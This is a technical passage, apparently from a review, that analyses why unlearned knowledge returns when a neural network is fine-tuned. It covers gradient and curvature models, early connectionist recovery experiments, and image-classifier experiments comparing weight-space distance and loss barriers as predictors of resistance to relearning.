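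But visible damage can't fully explain the recovery. RMU left the usefulness score close to normal, at 0.561, but extraction strength rose from 0.105 to 0.412 after fine-tuning on retain data, a larger recovery than after unlearning with gradient ascent. A near-normal benchmark score does not show that the retain gradient is small, so the reply may still hold here, but showing that requires measuring the gradient.

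The evidence is more direct in knowledge-graph embeddings. These represent each person, place or thing in a database by a list of numbers, and score a fact from the numbers of the two things it connects. To forget a fact, an unlearning method moves those numbers, which also makes true facts about the same things less believable. *When Forgotten Facts Return* attributes relearning to the repair of this damage, because continued training on true facts moves the shared numbers back and the forgotten fact returns with them. After one existing unlearning method, recovery exceeded that of a retrained model by 76% of the knowledge to be erased. More of the forgotten knowledge returned when the researchers removed from their own method a term that keeps the retained facts' scores near their original values.

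This mechanism depends on shared features as well as damage. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, give the first-order rule for one gradient step on retain data:

change in forget loss ≈ −η (g_F · g_R),

where g_F and g_R are now the gradients of the forget and retain losses at the current weights. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, lowering the retain loss lowers the forget loss too. If they are perpendicular, the retain data have no first-order effect on the forgotten material. And if g_R is zero, the change is zero however much the two datasets have in common. Shared features can direct a pull, but some remaining error on the fine-tuning data has to supply it.

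The features need not be factual. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies syntax as a hidden driver of recovery after training on harmless text. For small networks, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts directed reversal through shared features with the possibility that random-like drift is enough to undo a shallow edit. Early neural-network research proposed that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces might let even unrelated training help recovery.

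Sharing also affects unlearning itself. In Chang and Khanna's analysis of gradient difference, the updates from the forget loss and the retain loss tend to cancel where both losses curve in the same directions, and the model stays near the original minimum. The weights escape along directions in which the weighted forget loss curves more steeply than the retain loss. If the same linear approximation governs relearning, retain data should pull the weights back least for the forget data that are easiest to unlearn this way. Plain gradient ascent has no retain term to keep it out of directions in which the retain loss curves steeply, so it should be easier to reverse than gradient difference when both move the weights the same distance.

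### How much of the way back is needed

Another reply is that the weights don't have to return all the way to the original model. If the forget loss stays low along most of the path from the original model to the unlearned one and rises steeply only near the unlearned one, moving the weights even a short way back can restore much of the forgotten performance.

This reply makes relearning faster but removes the role of distance. If recovery requires covering a fixed fraction f of the way back, the quadratic model gives

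k ≈ −ln(1 − f) / (ηλ),

in which d does not appear. Going halfway along a direction with curvature 1, at a learning rate of 0.1, takes seven steps from a distance of 4 and seven from a distance of 400. Distance affects the count only when recovery requires coming within a fixed radius of the original weights. Which of the two conditions is closer to the truth depends on how the forget loss changes along the route, and a distance measurement contains no information about that.

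Fine-tuning can also move a model much closer to the original without restoring the forgotten answers. Suppose unlearning displaces a model by 4 along a direction with curvature 1 and by 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01, for a total distance of 4.12. After 20 fine-tuning steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the displacement is 0.49 along the first direction and 0.98 along the second, and the total distance has fallen by almost three quarters, to 1.09. But if the forgotten answers depend only on the low-curvature direction, 98% of the change that suppressed them remains.

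### The part of an edit that survives

*When Forgotten Facts Return* contains the closest published counterpart to this calculation. The researchers approximate continued training by a regression with a penalty σ on large changes, and set σ = 1/(ηT) for T steps at learning rate η. Along each direction, the fraction of the unlearning edit that survives is

σ / (λ + σ) = 1 / (1 + ηλT),

where λ now measures how strongly moving in that direction changes the scores of the facts in the continued training. Directions that leave those scores unchanged have λ = 0, and everything in them survives.

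Gradient descent in the quadratic model leaves (1 − ηλ)ᵀ instead. For model A after 20 steps, the two formulas give 33% and 12%, and for model B after 693 steps, they give 59% and 50%. *When Forgotten Facts Return* states that, in general, the amounts of the edit that the two procedures undo in each direction are within a factor of two of each other. The main prediction is the same for both procedures, that an edit lasts if it lies where later training has little effect.

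The researchers tested this by changing only the forgetting step of their method and keeping the depth of forgetting similar. They measured leakage as how much more the forgotten facts' ranking score rose than it did in a retrained model, where a score of 1 would mean that every forgotten fact ranked first. Leakage was 0.0250 with an ordinary forgetting objective and 0.0158 when the edit was confined to directions that leave the retained facts' scores unchanged. It was 0.0111 with their own method, which predicts how the model will respond to continued training and optimises against that response.

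Adding random distortion to the weights, by contrast, did not reduce leakage below the level seen with the ordinary objective. These results suggest that direction explains leakage better than distance does, in a system where the overlap between facts is unusually easy to calculate. The theory allows for the leakage that remained after the confined edit, because continued training included new facts whose effects were not apparent from the retained facts. The theory also treats the sensitivities as fixed and leaves out how the Adam optimiser, used in the experiments, rescales each weight's gradient.

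### Fine-tuning on the forget set

The objection that nothing pulls the model back is much weaker when the fine-tuning data include the forget set. Unlearning has usually raised the loss on that set, so the loss generally has a gradient, and gradient descent restores forgotten answers whether or not the weights approach θ₀.

Tran and Woo prove a bound for this case. For a convex loss and a suitable learning rate, their measure, the excess forget loss summed over relearning, is at most

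(λ₁ / λ_d) · (L(θᵤ) − L_min),

where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the forget loss's Hessian at the unlearned model, and L_min is the lowest forget loss attainable. Distance from the original model does not enter. Two models with the same excess loss and the same ratio of curvatures have the same bound, even if one is a hundred times as far away.

The result matches the quadratic model, where the steepest direction limits the learning rate and progress is slowest in the flattest direction. But it is an upper bound, so a large ratio allows slow relearning but does not guarantee it. Neural networks also violate the assumptions, since their losses are not convex. If even one direction is perfectly flat, the ratio becomes infinite and the bound no longer rules anything out.

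### An account based on outputs

Fast relearning can also be explained without distance or barriers. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study the probability that a language model's answer belongs to a chosen set, such as safe answers. To calculate how one fine-tuning step changes this probability, they use the model's outputs and a matrix that describes how training on one piece of text affects the model's output on another. They assume that this matrix's structure stays roughly constant during fine-tuning.

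The change has two parts. A "driving force" depends on whether the new training data resemble answers inside or outside the set. A "rebound force" depends on the model's present state. In the simplest case, where raising the score of one token has no effect on the others' scores, the rebound is

−p · S_in + (1 − p) · S_out.

Here p is the probability that the model's answer is in the set, and S_in and S_out measure how much the model concentrates its next-token probability on a few tokens when its answer will fall inside and outside the set, respectively. With both at 0.5, the rebound is −0.4 when p is 0.9 and +0.4 when p is 0.1, so it works against whichever behaviour is dominant.

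If the set consists of answers that reveal forgotten material, an unlearned model has a low p, and the rebound favours recovery. But a factor of p(1 − p) also multiplies both forces. It is 0.09 when p is 0.1 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so deeply suppressed answers should start to return slowly. This is an extrapolation, because Huang and colleagues tested their theory on safety training, on misbehaviour induced by fine-tuning, and on the sentiment of a model's text. They found that when later training had weakened a behaviour instilled by earlier training, the model relearned it faster than it had first learned it. They attribute the speed to a trace that the earlier training leaves in the model's conditional probabilities, even when its visible behaviour has largely changed back.

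### The limit that Adam sets

The derivation of premise 3 used gradient descent, whose steps are proportional to the gradient and are therefore tiny in flat directions. Researchers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's averaged gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient. A weight with a small but steady gradient then moves about as fast as one with a large gradient.

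Assume that no weight moves by more than the learning rate η in one step. This is roughly right, although a sudden large gradient after a quiet period can move a weight a few times further. In a model with N weights, a step then has a length of at most η√N, and covering a distance D takes at least

k ≥ D / (η√N)

steps. For 1.2 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, the longest possible step is about 0.35. A distance of 0.9, roughly that of the LLaMA model after gradient ascent, requires at least 3 steps. A distance of 120, roughly that after pruning, requires about 346. These are back-of-the-envelope estimates, not published measurements.

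These estimates are minimums because they assume that every weight moves at full speed in the right direction at every step, and that unlearning spread its change evenly over the weights. Pruning instead concentrates the change in some of the weights. If the entire displacement of 120 were in one weight out of every twenty, each of those weights would have to move by about 0.0155, which takes roughly 1,550 steps. The estimates also leave out weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each AdamW step.

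Unlike the formula for gradient descent, this limit is proportional to distance and does not depend on curvature. In an idealised case where Adam moves models A and B by exactly 0.1 per step along their directions, A needs 35 steps and B needs 5, which reverses the earlier order. In real training, random variation between batches can exceed the gradient in a flat direction, so that successive steps partly cancel. A weight with no gradient still does not move, so the objection that flatness supplies no pull still applies under Adam. But where there is a steady pull, distance should matter more under Adam than under gradient descent.

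Chen, Hsieh and colleagues fine-tune with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, and their shortest relearning runs last about 50 steps. Under the assumption above, 50 steps can move the LLaMA model a distance of at most about 17. That is more than enough to reverse gradient ascent but far too little to reverse pruning, so a pruned model that regains any knowledge in such a run must do so without fully returning to its original weights.

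## Why training on something unrelated can restore a memory: results from early neural networks

Decades before machine unlearning became a research field, neural network researchers noticed that a network could regain forgotten material without being retrained on it. In a 1986 chapter on Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, Hinton and Sejnowski described this effect in a network that had learned a set of associations between input and output patterns. After other changes had damaged the network's performance, retraining it on some of the associations also improved its performance on the rest. Later work claimed that training on unrelated material could have the same effect, and explained the effect by the geometry of weight space.

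### Retraining on part of a forgotten set

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, measured the effect in a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. They trained it on 100 associations between random strings of ten binary digits until it knew them all. They then "blurred" these associations by training the network on five new random ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in the retraining, performance on the other 50 improved almost as much as on the retrained 50. The same happened when they retrained on only 10 and tested the other 90.

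They explained this by the fact that the network spreads each association over many weights, so retraining on some associations pushes all the weights back toward their old values. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998), by Atkins and Murre, supports this explanation for networks with hidden units. Across different learning conditions, the amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back.

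To calculate the size of the effect, Hinton and Plaut analysed a simpler network without hidden units, whose weights they disturbed with random noise. Two random patterns of zeros and ones have about half of their active inputs in common. Noise that disturbs the output for one pattern therefore tends to disturb the output for the other in the same direction, and correcting the first partly corrects the second. The shared inputs enter the calculation twice, once in the errors and once in the correction, so a small step on one association helps another by ½ × ½ = 0.25 times as much as a step on that other association would. With 50 retrained associations, the expected improvement on an association outside the 50, relative to one inside, is

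50 × 0.25 / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.943.

This ratio holds only at the start of retraining. Retraining first removes the part of the noise that affects the retrained associations, and the benefit to the other associations fades as that part shrinks.

Hinton and Plaut calculated that the effect occurs whatever the length of the noise vector, as long as its direction is random. They had at first expected the effect to require a starting point near the original weights.

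### The hypersphere argument

Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, made a more surprising claim, that a network usually improves on a half-forgotten task when it starts learning an unrelated one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Let A be the weights of a network that performs perfectly on the original task, and assume that performance worsens steadily with distance from A.
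2. Forgetting moves the weights to a point B at distance r from A, in a random direction. B is then a random point on a hypersphere (a sphere in many dimensions) centred on A.
3. Training on the new task moves the weights in a straight line toward C, a point that solves the new task. C lies at distance d from A, and its position does not depend on where A and B are.
4. If the line from B to C first passes through the inside of the hypersphere, the weights initially get closer to A, and performance on the original task improves for a while.

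If C is itself inside the hypersphere, the line always passes through the inside. If C is outside, the line misses the inside only when B lies on the cap of the hypersphere that faces C. The edge of this cap is at an angle φ from the direction of C, where cos φ = r/d. For a network with n weights, the chance of a miss is the cap's share of the whole surface,

R = ∫₀^φ sinⁿ⁻²(x) dx / ∫₀^π sinⁿ⁻²(x) dx.

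The cap always covers less than half of the surface. If d/r stays fixed, its share shrinks toward zero as n grows, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. If C is ten times as far from A as B is, the chance that training initially brings the weights closer to A is 53% with two weights, 84% with 100 and more than 99.9% with 1,000.

### How much closer the weights get

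The formula gives the probability of an approach but not its size. In a high-dimensional space, two independent directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the lines from A to B and from A to C meet at roughly a right angle. The closest that the line from B to C comes to A is then

rd / √(r² + d²).

With d = 10r, the minimum distance from A is 0.995r, only 0.5% less than at the start. The weights reach this point after 1% of the path to C. After 2% they are as far from A as when they started, and at C they are ten times as far. To halve the distance, C would have to be within about 0.58r of A, closer to the original weights than the forgotten state is.

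The geometry can therefore explain why unrelated training might help more often than it hurts, but not a near-complete recovery like the one Feng and colleagues reported after fine-tuning on five examples. Retain data differ because a solution for them lies at or near A, so the pull in the quadratic model could bring the weights most of the way back in any number of dimensions.

### What happened in the experiments

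Harvey and Stone tested the prediction on a network the same size as Hinton and Plaut's, again with 100 random associations as the original task. In the first experiment, they caused forgetting by training on five new associations, which moved the weights by about 7 on average. They then trained on another five and tracked the error on the original 100. Of 380 runs, 63.4% improved after one epoch, but the proportion fell below half after the fifth. In the second experiment, they caused forgetting by adding a random vector of length 7 to the weights. This time 65.3% of the runs improved after one epoch, and the proportion stayed above half for all 50 epochs.

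These proportions are well below what the argument predicts. The network had 2,000 connection weights. With that many, the formula gives a success rate near 65% only if C is more than 100 times as far from A as B is. Yet learning five associations had moved the weights by only about 7 in the first experiment, and the new task was also to learn five associations. The 380 runs of that experiment were not independent tests, because they all started from the same trained network and reused the same 20 sets of new associations. Harvey and Stone acknowledged that the effect was weaker than predicted. Their graphs show how many runs improved but not by how much.

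They named four weak points in their assumptions:

- The error surface is irregular, so training does not follow a straight line.
- Forgetting caused by training on another task may favour some directions over others.
- Many settings of the weights solve the new task equally well, and training may head for the nearest, in which case C is not independent of the starting point.
- The forgotten state may vary in fewer dimensions than the network has weights, which can lower the chance of recovery.

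The third point may be the most damaging to the argument, which depends on C staying fixed when forgetting moves the weights to B. Because C is fixed, the move from B to C includes a small component back toward A. If training instead finds a new solution close to B, that component can disappear, and a small first step is about as likely to lead away from A as toward it.

Harvey and Stone also mention Hinton's suggestion that error on the original task could fall without the memory returning. Training on the new task may make the network's outputs less extreme, which lowers the squared error on the original task because moderate outputs have a smaller average error than extreme wrong ones. A step count based on correct answers would be less open to this explanation than one based on loss.

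### Recovery after random drift

People show a similar effect. In a 2001 experiment, participants learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard and, after a period of forgetting, relearned some of them. Their memory for the other letters also improved, though not every similar study has found this. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, called the effect free-lunch learning and proved that it occurs in linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

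Suppose that such a network has n weights and learns two sets of associations, no more than n in total. Random noise then shifts the weights by a vector v, and the network relearns only the second set, which contains n₂ associations. Each gradient step is a combination of the relearned input patterns, so training can change the weights only in the directions that those patterns span. It ends at the nearest point where the network gets the second set right. If P is the projection onto those directions, relearning changes the displacement from the original weights from v to

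v − Pv.

The relearned patterns span n₂ of the n dimensions. If v has a random direction, relearning removes a fraction n₂/n of its squared length on average, and the expected error on the first set falls by the same fraction. For a network with 100 weights and two sets of 50 patterns, the error on the first set should fall by half. Stone and Jupp simulated this 1,000 times and found an average recovery of about half, with little variation between runs. This recovery lasts to the end of relearning, unlike the brief improvements in the earlier experiments.

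The effect is weaker in networks with more spare weights. Relearning 90 of 100 associations removes 90% of the error on the other 10 in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in one with 1,000. Recovery from random drift should therefore be small in a network whose weights far outnumber the constraints that fine-tuning imposes.

The proof also requires each set to be small enough that relearning it doesn't determine all the weights. If each set has at least as many associations as the network has weights, relearning one set determines every weight. Performance on the other set can then improve even in a network that never learned it.

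Stone and Jupp also considered learning new associations instead of relearning the second set, which is closer to Harvey and Stone's experiment. The expected benefit to the first set equals that of relearning minus a penalty for the changes the new material requires. This penalty does not depend on how much the network has forgotten, so unrelated learning helps on average only after enough forgetting.

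These are averages over random directions, and individual directions can give very different results. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) shows that from some starting points, relearning one set restores the other perfectly. This happens when v lies entirely in the span of the relearned patterns. If v has the same length but is perpendicular to all of them, the network still gets those patterns right, so the gradient is zero and relearning restores nothing.

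### Decay toward zero reverses the result

Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, kept the linear network but induced forgetting by multiplying all the weights by a factor s (s = 0.5 halves every weight) instead of adding noise. Relearning one set then made performance on the other set worse on average.

Decay shrinks every output by the same factor. Relearning the second set restores its outputs and also changes the outputs for the first set, because both sets use the same weights. But the two sets' targets are unrelated, so this change is as likely to move an output in the first set away from its target as toward it. Moving away raises the squared error more than moving the same distance toward the target lowers it, so the error on the first set increases on average.

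A hypothetical network with two weights illustrates the calculation. The first association has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. The second has the input (0.6, 0.8) and a target that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The weights decay to half their size, and the network then relearns only the second association.

| | Second target 1 | Second target −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (1, 0.5) | (1, −2) |
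| Weights after decay | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, −1) |
| Weights after relearning | (0.8, 0.65) | (0.2, −1.4) |
| Distance from the original, before relearning | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Distance from the original, after relearning | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Error on the first association, before relearning | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error on the first association, after relearning | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Relearning raises the average error on the first association from 0.25 to 0.34, an increase of 36%. If random noise had caused the forgetting in the same network, relearning would have reduced the expected error by 36%, whatever the length of the noise vector.

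The case with a target of −1 shows that distance is not a reliable measure of recovery. Relearning brings the weights closer to the original, yet the error on the first association more than doubles. Relearning cannot increase the distance in this kind of network, because the original weights also solve the relearned set and training ends at the solution nearest to where it started.

Stone and Jupp ran 100 simulations of decay of the weights in a network with 100 inputs and two sets of 50 associations. Relearning one set increased the average error on the other, and the increase was larger the more the weights had decayed. They predicted an increase of (1 − s)² per association. Decay alone had already produced an average error of that size, so relearning half the associations roughly doubles the error on the other half.

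Whether relearning helped or hurt therefore depended on the direction in which forgetting moved the weights, as well as how far it moved them. Both kinds of forgetting resemble unlearning methods for image classifiers that add noise to the weights or shrink them. Other unlearning methods choose a direction based on the data to be forgotten, and neither average applies directly to those methods.

### Recovery without random geometry

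Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that training only on new facts can also bring back old ones in a modern network, but for a different reason. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on biographies of two groups of fictitious people. The two groups had different sets of possible answers, such as different cities for their hometowns. They then fine-tuned the model on facts about new people whose answers came only from the second group's set. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both sets, recall only declined slowly.

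Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the network's activations. Early in fine-tuning, the activations for all the facts, old and new, move in a common direction that favours the new answers. Because normalisation layers hold the overall size of the activations fixed, a large common shift shrinks the differences that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes with them, so further training reverses it and the old facts become accessible again. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the later decline.

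Palit and colleagues found the same sequence in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, when they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. Fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers also suppressed old facts, but these did not return. They attribute the difference to the fact that a product's type hints at its maker, which keeps the common shift useful, though they note that the two datasets differ in other ways. In both cases the fine-tuning itself caused the forgetting, so neither result shows that unrelated data can undo earlier unlearning.

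They also edited the fine-tuned language model directly, removing the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the suppressed facts after both kinds of fine-tuning. Subtracting a random change of the same size from each matrix had no effect on recall.

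## Image classifiers: distance, connectivity and recovery compared

The claim that distance and linear mode connectivity predict resistance to relearning comes from experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues on small image classifiers. Networks of this size take little compute to train, so the researchers could compare every unlearned model with a retrained one. They removed individual training images rather than a body of knowledge, so it was clear exactly what the forget set contained.

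### Design of the experiment

The main network was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. It was trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The forget set held 500 images, either from the airplane class alone or from all ten classes. Original training lasted 300 epochs, followed by 100 epochs of unlearning and 10 of relearning.

With 128 images per step, one epoch on the 49,500 retain images takes 387 steps, so the ten epochs of retain-only relearning took 3,870 steps. That is about 3% of the 117,300 steps in the original training, and the learning rate was ten times lower. Other runs added 10 or 100 images from the forget set to the retain data. The accuracy figures for forgotten images come from a fixed part of the forget set that no relearning run used.

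Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy throughout relearning but compared the methods mainly by final accuracy. This comparison measures how much performance returns in a fixed number of steps. It can distinguish models that recover from models that don't, but it can't rank two models that both return to 100%.

### Why the forget set had to be atypical

A network classifies a typical image correctly whether or not it trained on that image. When the forget set consisted of typical airplanes, the retrained model classified essentially all of them correctly before any relearning. A high score after relearning is therefore not evidence that anything survived in the weights. A random sample of airplanes gave nearly the same result, since most images are typical.

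Typical images can also make a poor method look thorough. Random relabelling trains the network on the forget set with a new random label for each image at every step. It made the network forget the typical airplanes completely, which left it much further from the retrained model than the original network was.

Siddiqui and colleagues therefore used published consistency scores to select atypical images. The retrained model classified fewer than half of the atypical airplanes correctly, so any recovery in accuracy would be visible. A random forget set can also be informative when the dataset is harder. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Tran and Woo removed a random 30% of the training data, and their retrained model classified only 47% of the removed images correctly.

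The CIFAR-10 findings thus concern images that a network has to memorise one by one. Arbitrary facts, such as an invented author's birthplace, are similar in that a model can't work them out from related examples.

### Recovery from retain data alone

The three methods that failed badly on atypical images were random relabelling, SCRUB and circuit breakers. SCRUB pushes the network's outputs on forget images away from the original model's, while keeping its outputs on retain images close to the original's. Circuit breakers, first used on language models, do much the same to the network's activations. After unlearning with these methods, accuracy on the forgotten images was near 50%, about where it should be. Fine-tuning on retain data alone raised it to nearly 100%.

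The retrained model's accuracy hardly changed under the same fine-tuning, so the unlearned networks must have kept the information. When the forget set came from all ten classes, even 100 other forget images in the fine-tuning data did not raise the retrained model's accuracy on the test portion, while many unlearned models again returned to nearly 100%.

Tests based on outputs did not predict this. Siddiqui and colleagues ran a simple membership inference attack, which uses a network's loss on an image to predict whether the network was trained on it. The attack was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB's model and 52.2% for the retrained model, compared with 50% for guessing, although only SCRUB's model later recovered.

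Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method designed to resist relearning, takes an already unlearned model and trains it further against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its developers had reported success with language models, but it did not make the image classifiers any more resistant to relearning. It also took about nine hours to run, compared with two and a half for the other methods.

When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned a SCRUB model on CIFAR-10's test images, which the network had never trained on, it recovered less of the forgotten performance than when they used retain images. The gap narrowed as they added forget-set images. Under the quadratic model, the gap may arise because the original weights lie at or near a minimum of the loss on the retain images but not of the loss on the test images, so training on test images should pull the weights less directly toward the original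 model. Part of the gap could also come from shorter training, because ten epochs on 10,000 test images take only 790 steps.

### Distance and barriers among existing methods

To explain why some unlearning methods resisted relearning better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far twelve methods moved the weights from those of the original model. Random relabelling, SCRUB and circuit breakers moved them only a short way. Two methods with better resistance moved them further. One fine-tunes on the retain set with strong weight decay. The other, L1-sparse, replaces the decay with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. Fine-tuning on the retain set with no penalty failed to make the network forget.

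Storing the weights at lower precision brings back forgotten knowledge in some language models, probably because rounding returns many weights to their old values. It did not do so in the classifiers, whose weights had moved a short distance but still too far for rounding to reverse. Their accuracy on the forget set stayed level as precision fell, until at around 8 bits per weight the networks collapsed and labelled every image an airplane. This gave them a perfect score on a forget set of airplanes, which could be mistaken for recovered knowledge.

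To test linear mode connectivity, Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy on the test, retain and forget sets along the line from the original model to each of five others. Accuracy fell sharply between the original and the retrained model, although both had started from the same random weights, but not between the original and the SCRUB model. They also report such barriers for weight decay and L1-sparse. Cheng and Amiri, whose experiments also include CIFAR-10, conclude from linear connectivity that most approximate methods produce models that work differently from retrained ones.

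These plots show accuracy, not loss, so they don't show the barrier height defined earlier. The averaged networks also use averaged batch-normalisation statistics, the stored values that ResNet-18 uses to scale each layer's activations to a standard size. These statistics may not suit the averaged weights, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

Batch normalisation also makes the distances harder to interpret. If all the weights leading into a normalised layer are halved, normalisation cancels the change once its statistics have adjusted, and the network computes practically the same function. Some of the distance that weight decay produces may therefore be shrinkage that barely affects what the network computes.

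Among the existing methods, the models that recovered were close to the original in weight space with no loss barrier in between, while those that resisted better were further away and behind a barrier. Because distance and barriers varied together, finding out which one matters requires changing one without the other.

### Changing distance and barriers on purpose

Siddiqui and colleagues built three methods that come close to such a test. The simplest, Weight Distortion, adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. In a network of 11 million weights, noise of this size moves the model by about

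0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66.

Weight Distortion adds noise to the trained weights that is about as large as the random values training might have started from, so it amounts to a partial restart. A common rule for choosing those starting values gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 in ResNet-18's widest layers, which hold most of its weights.

The second method, Weight Dist Reg, adds a term to the training objective that rewards Euclidean distance from the original model, and another term keeps the retain loss low. These two methods produced the largest distances of all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 they resisted relearning much better than the earlier ones.

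Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) instead raises the loss barrier between the original and current weights. At each step, it averages the two sets of weights and raises the resulting model's loss on both retain and forget images, while lowering the current model's loss on the retain set. Lubana and colleagues had developed the technique to make networks rely on different features. Here, it produced a higher barrier than the other methods, but the model stayed fairly close to the original. It resisted relearning less well than the two methods that increased distance.

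Siddiqui and colleagues conclude from this comparison that distance is a more reliable predictor than connectivity. They suggest that CBFT is weaker because it acts on the network's outputs and affects the weights only indirectly. It may also be weaker because it raises the loss at only one point on one line, which fine-tuning can go around. A barrier that arises without anyone aiming for it, as in the retrained model, may be a sign of broader differences between two networks that need not accompany a barrier built on purpose.

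The same doubt applies to distance once a method optimises for it. In a network with batch normalisation, a method can increase distance by enlarging the weights, which barely changes the outputs. A fine-tuning step of a given size then changes the weights proportionally less, so the model could relearn slowly without having lost any knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues did not separate growth in the weights from changes in their direction, so it is unclear how much this growth contributed to their results.

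Adding noise doesn't optimize an objective, so it can't exploit the reward in this way, but it may delay recovery by increasing the distance the weights must move back. If relearning used Adam, as the original training did, Adam's limit on step length means that undoing a displacement of 66 would take at least about 2,000 steps at the learning rate of 0.00001, which is over half the relearning run. Lack of time is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because the accuracy of the most resistant models hardly rose as relearning continued, and a network that was still recovering should have kept improving.

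Resistance also improved substantially when Siddiqui and colleagues applied CBFT or the distance reward as a second stage, to a model that had already undergone SCRUB or circuit breakers. This is better causal evidence than the comparison between methods, because the first stage is the same with and without the addition. But the second stage also adds another round of training on the retain set, which changes more than distance.

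### How much the numbers support

The most detailed figures come from a test of whether shorter unlearning would be enough. They cover weight decay and Weight Distortion on CIFAR-10, with relearning on retain data alone. The second-to-last column is calculated from the published accuracies, assuming the original model classified every forget image correctly.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget accuracy before relearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Share of the lost accuracy regained | Test accuracy after relearning |
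|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.50% | 99.28% | 87% | 93.37% |
| Weight decay | 30 | 77.75% | 93.63% | 71% | 93.22% |
| Weight decay | 50 | 60.00% | 82.16% | 55% | 93.08% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.75% | 66.14% | 42% | 92.80% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.50% | 61.07% | 31% | 90.14% |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.75% | 61.38% | 18% | 89.86% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.75% | 58.59% | 24% | 89.64% |

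With weight decay, longer unlearning made recovery less complete. This fits the distance account if weight decay kept moving the weights away from the original model, but Siddiqui and colleagues give no distances for the shorter runs. Measuring them would have helped test whether recovery depends on distance within a single method. Weight Distortion moves the weights all at once, and one epoch of repair made the model almost as resistant to relearning as 100 epochs did.

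That speed is useful in practice because a hundred epochs of unlearning took about two and a half hours and the original training about three, so a developer with time for all hundred epochs could nearly retrain the model instead. But neither method matches the retrained model, which stayed below 50% after relearning, compared with 58.59% for the best result in the table.

Siddiqui and colleagues report a trade-off: the methods that best resist relearning also have the lowest test accuracy. An almost untouched model scored about 94%, while the Weight Distortion models scored about 90%, even after relearning had repaired some of the damage. Part of the apparent resistance may therefore be general damage, since a damaged network probably misclassifies atypical images first. However, the gap in test accuracy is only about four points, compared with nearly 40 in forget accuracy, so general damage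 is unlikely to explain most of the resistance.

Results on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, are harder to interpret:

| Model | Forget accuracy before relearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Test accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 67.53% | 63.53% | 86.40% |
| SCRUB | 85.71% | 93.40% | 86.47% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.03% | 78.86% | 84.71% |
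| Weight Dist Reg | 84.42% | 73.87% | 84.31% |

Before relearning, SCRUB and Weight Dist Reg had almost the same accuracy on the forget set, and neither had forgotten enough by the standard of the retrained model. The same retain-only fine-tuning then raised SCRUB's accuracy by 8 points and lowered Weight Dist Reg's by 11. This suggests that the weights affect relearning in a way that outputs don't reveal. But Weight Dist Reg did part of its forgetting during the relearning attack, which is different from resisting relearning of what it had already forgotten. The sample is also small, since the accuracies before relearning all match whole numbers of images out of 77, and SCRUB and Weight Dist Reg therefore differed by only one image.

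Weight Dist Reg, the distance reward, became vulnerable to relearning on ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights. Siddiqui and colleagues had reused their settings from ResNet-18, and they suspect that these did not suit the larger network. (Their discussion then lists Weight Dist Reg among the robust methods, probably by mistake for Weight Distortion.) They report distances only for ResNet-18, so the failure could count against distance as a predictor, if the model moved far and recovered anyway, or in its favour, if the reward failed to move the model.

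CBFT did better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, showing significant resistance to relearning. This weakens the case for ranking distance above connectivity, but the CIFAR-100 forget set contained only 50 images of apples, so the evidence is limited.

Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment once, arguing that the differences were already large. A single run is reasonable for showing a jump from 50% to nearly 100%, but less so for ranking methods with similar results. Their evidence that distance predicts resistance is a visual comparison of charts, and they report no correlation coefficient between distance and recovery. Twelve methods that fall roughly into a close, vulnerable group and a distant, resistant group would give a high correlation even if distance didn't predict resistance within either group.

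Those groups also differ in how they treat the forget images. SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling train the network to behave differently on them. Weight decay, L1-sparse, Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg never train on them. These methods disturb or constrain the weights and keep training on the retain set, so the network gradually loses what it learned from the forget images. Distance may therefore be a proxy for whether a method suppresses a response or stops maintaining it. Siddiqui and colleagues make a similar distinction in their conclusion, where they expect methods that act only on outputs or activations to resist relearning poorly. Chen and colleagues later disputed the use of distance alone as a predictor for language models.

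### Why noise helps here when it aids recovery elsewhere

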